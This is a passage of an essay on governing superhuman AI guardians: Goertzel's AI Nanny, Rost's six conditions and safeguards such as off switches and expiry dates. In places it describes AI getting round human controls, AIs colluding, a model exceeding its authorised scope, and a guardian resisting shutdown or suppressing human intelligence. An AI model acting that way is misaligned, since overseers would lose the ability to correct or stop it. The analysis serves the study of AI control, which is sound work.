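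They think that safety requires giving a generally intelligent machine moral authority too. But an AI can have good values without enforcing them on anyone. It could refuse to help Ruth write a dishonest reference for her nephew and still let her write it herself. This difference shrinks as people come to depend on the AI, because if Ruth can't send a letter without its help, its refusal has the same effect as a ban. People might still accept some enforcement for the benefits it brings, as in Price and Vold's example of an AI that allocates healthcare. Senior doctors would lose some of their discretion, but patients who had been subject to a doctor's prejudices might gain more than the doctors lost.

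### A nanny for two hundred years

Goertzel thought nobody knew how to build anything like Yudkowsky's machines. He proposed a machine that would be easier to build, to protect people while they worked out how to handle the Singularity, the point at which machines far more intelligent than humans transform the world. He argued that nobody can halt technology, that ever smaller groups will be able to do ever more damage with it, and that humans can't watch everyone who might do it. His AI Nanny would be "somewhat" more intelligent than people, by which he meant perhaps as far above them as they are above apes. It would have access to surveillance systems everywhere and control a huge number of robots. Besides blocking dangerous technology, it would help end disease, scarcity and involuntary death.

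The Nanny's builders would give it strong inhibitions against changing its goals, rapidly changing its own intelligence, or doing anything that a large majority would oppose if they knew about it beforehand. It would also have to stay open to thoughtful people's suggestions that it had misunderstood its goals. But the Nanny itself would judge what the majority would oppose and which suggestions were good, and none of these requirements protects a minority. Goertzel replies only "Oops" to his own scenario in which someone notices a fatal flaw just after the launch, when nobody could undo it.

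The 200-year limit is only partly reassuring, because the Nanny must then hand control of the world to a more intelligent AI rather than to people. Goertzel suggested that people might launch the Nanny again if nobody had learned to build a safe successor by then. His later paper, *Should Humanity Build a Global AI Nanny to Delay the Singularity* (2012), also considers a version that would prevent the Singularity forever.

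The Nanny may not be much easier to build, either. LessWrong's *Nanny AI* reports an objection by Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon that making a Nanny safe would require solving most of the problems of making a superintelligence friendly. Goertzel's best answer is that the Nanny doesn't have to keep its goals intact while making itself vastly more intelligent. That removes one hard problem, but a machine that commands the world's robots still has to understand its goals correctly from the start.

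Goertzel called the plan odious, but he defended it by comparing it to government, which he also found odious yet necessary. However, citizens could not vote out the Nanny as they can a government.

### Rost's six conditions

Luck's story of the two futures justified only a narrow power to prevent catastrophes, and the AI that Rost describes comes closest to having only that power. It might watch for threats to human survival or check that countries comply with a treaty, while national and local governments keep every power they have not explicitly delegated. Rost assumes the AI at least tries to do its job, and asks whether it would meet six conditions for governing people acceptably.

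| Condition | What it requires | Rost's finding |
|---|---|---|
| Legitimacy | It has a right to govern, for reasons citizens can assess | Fails, and needs new political theory |
| Accountability | It is open, has to justify itself, and can face sanctions | Depends on technical progress |
| Corrigibility | Human institutions can correct it or shut it down | Depends on technical progress |
| Non-domination | People can effectively contest and control what it does | Fails, and needs new political theory |
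| Subsidiarity | It acts only where lower levels of government can't, and its powers don't spread | Fails, but better institutions might repair it |
| Resilience | Society can carry on if it breaks down | Fails, but better institutions might repair it |

All four failures come from the gap in intelligence. Citizens can't assess reasons that no human mind could follow, even if the AI sets them all out. They can't control an AI that can get round their controls. Every success also tempts legislatures to delegate more, and in a crisis people would probably forgive an AI that exceeded its powers and saved them. A society that relies on one very capable AI has nothing to fall back on if it fails.

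Rost thinks institutions might fix the last two failures. Independent reviewers could enforce the limits on the AI's authority, and several AIs could check one another so that everything didn't depend on a single AI.

His most useful observation is that ordinary safeguards would fail together. A central bank may explain itself badly, but it still has to answer to a parliament that can replace its leaders. One safeguard can make up for weaknesses in another because the parliament can judge for itself whether inflation is under control. If overseers can't judge an AI's work, its explanations, hearings and the threat of sanctions all become ineffective.

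The framework is Rost's own synthesis and has no special authority, and he declares that he directs an organisation that studies how to govern such systems. He rejects a proposal if it fails any single condition, though he admits that existing institutions don't meet all six perfectly. A critic might say that he took his standards from democratic theory, so a superhuman ruler was bound to fail them. He replies that the same standards give mixed results for central banks, the European Commission and other existing bodies. Those results show that the standards can be used to distinguish between human institutions, but they don't show that any superintelligence could have passed.

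Rost also assumes too quickly that a superhuman mind's decisions would be incomprehensible. A solution can be very hard to find but easy to check. The grandmasters who studied AlphaZero's moves could learn from some ideas they would not have found themselves. Inspectors could check a guardian's report that a laboratory is growing smallpox, but not its prediction that a harmless-looking line of research will end in disaster in thirty years. The first kind of warning could be legitimate by Rost's own standard, so a guardian might have authority to act only on threats that people can confirm.

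The two conditions that he leaves to technical progress would also affect his verdict on domination. He defines corrigibility as the ability of human institutions to stop the AI using only abilities they have. If engineers achieved that, people would have a real check on the AI, and non-domination would be less hopeless. They would still have to know when to use the check. That is especially hard with a guardian that prevents catastrophes, because a year without a disaster looks the same whether the guardian prevented one or there was never any danger.

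### Five safeguards

A right to contest decisions, like the one European platform workers are gaining, gives little protection against a guardian that nobody can stop. In 2001 Yudkowsky described a simple brake for an AI still under development. An AI that normally made about 1,000 improvements to itself a day would stop improving itself after 50,000 unchecked improvements, and shut down at 51,000. He thought the brake would work only until the AI could notice it, after which the AI would have to agree with the reason for stopping. Staying within limits is already a practical problem. Reuters reported in September 2026 that a leading model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope (*OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*). Even if an off switch worked perfectly, people might not dare to use it. If the guardian makes Ruth's medicine and runs the water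 supply, she has good reason to vote against switching it off, however badly it behaves.

A right to leave an AI guardian would protect people better if they could go somewhere outside its reach. Yudkowsky's Sysop would let people stay on Earth and refuse its technology, but it would keep watching for anyone there who built a weapon or created minds to torture. If it stopped watching, people who opted out might be free of it but unprotected from the most dangerous among them. A guardian can't let people leave completely and still protect the victims of others who leave.

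If several AIs check one another, the risk depends on how they share power. Suppose each AI has an independent 1 per cent chance of being dangerous. If 100 of them each rule their own territory, as in Yudkowsky's pack of cards, the chance that at least one is dangerous is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63 per cent. If instead three AIs must decide everything by majority, the chance that two or more are dangerous is only about 0.03 per cent. This assumes that their faults are unrelated, but three AIs built by similar methods from similar data may share the same fault, which would bring the risk back to 1 per cent. They might also find it easier to agree with one another than with us.

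Expiry dates have worked for human rulers. Rost describes how the Roman Senate could appoint a dictator for at most six months. In 458 BC Cincinnatus took the post, dealt with a military crisis in sixteen days and resigned. But he had to go on living among Romans who expected him to step down, and emergency powers in modern states have tended to outlast their emergencies. After 200 years under an AI guardian, none of the voters deciding whether to renew its authority would remember life without it, and much of what they knew about that life would have come from the guardian. A ten-year limit would avoid this problem at the first renewal, but not after many renewals.

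The gap in intelligence might shrink if people became more intelligent. Yudkowsky wanted extrapolated volition to give humanity "a breathing space to grow up", and he advised people to change themselves slowly. The gap will not close if the guardian improves faster than people do, so Goertzel's limit on how fast the Nanny may change its own intelligence would help. But his proposal also requires the Nanny to prevent any technology that threatens its ability to carry out its goals. People intelligent enough to overrule the Nanny might count as such a threat, which would give it a reason to keep people from becoming that intelligent.

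### Losing influence without a guardian

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) argues that people could also lose control of their societies through many small steps, without anyone building a guardian or any AI seizing power. Economies, states and cultures serve people partly because they depend on people to work, pay taxes and take part. As AI replaces people in each role, that dependence weakens. A government that gets most of its revenue from AI companies, like one funded mainly by oil, has less need to please its citizens. These changes can reinforce one another, because companies that no longer need workers can use their wealth to influence laws and public opinion.

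Each step may make sense for whoever takes it. Ruth's nursery might replace her because its competitors have replaced their staff, and her town might let an AI plan its budget because the AI does it better. She could still vote, and she could still buy a ticket to Lisbon if she had the money. Nobody would have set out to take away her influence, so she would find it hard to say whose decision she wanted reversed.

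One reply is that Ruth would have an AI too. A loyal assistant could read every proposed law, warn her about the ones that would hurt her and help her organise opposition, but it would not give her back the bargaining power of a worker who can go on strike. A better reply is that influence doesn't always depend on being useful. Pensioners do little paid work, yet politicians court them because they vote, and the law protects their savings. But pensioners live in countries that still need most of their citizens, and there has not yet been a modern democracy that didn't.

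Kulveit and his colleagues offer a forecast, and governments could respond to it while people still have influence, for instance by reserving certain decisions for humans or giving everyone a share of the income from AI. If governments don't respond, the result could resemble a guardian with very wide powers and, unlike Goertzel's Nanny, no list of things it must not do. Rost's legislatures would reach the same result by continuing to delegate to an AI because it does well.
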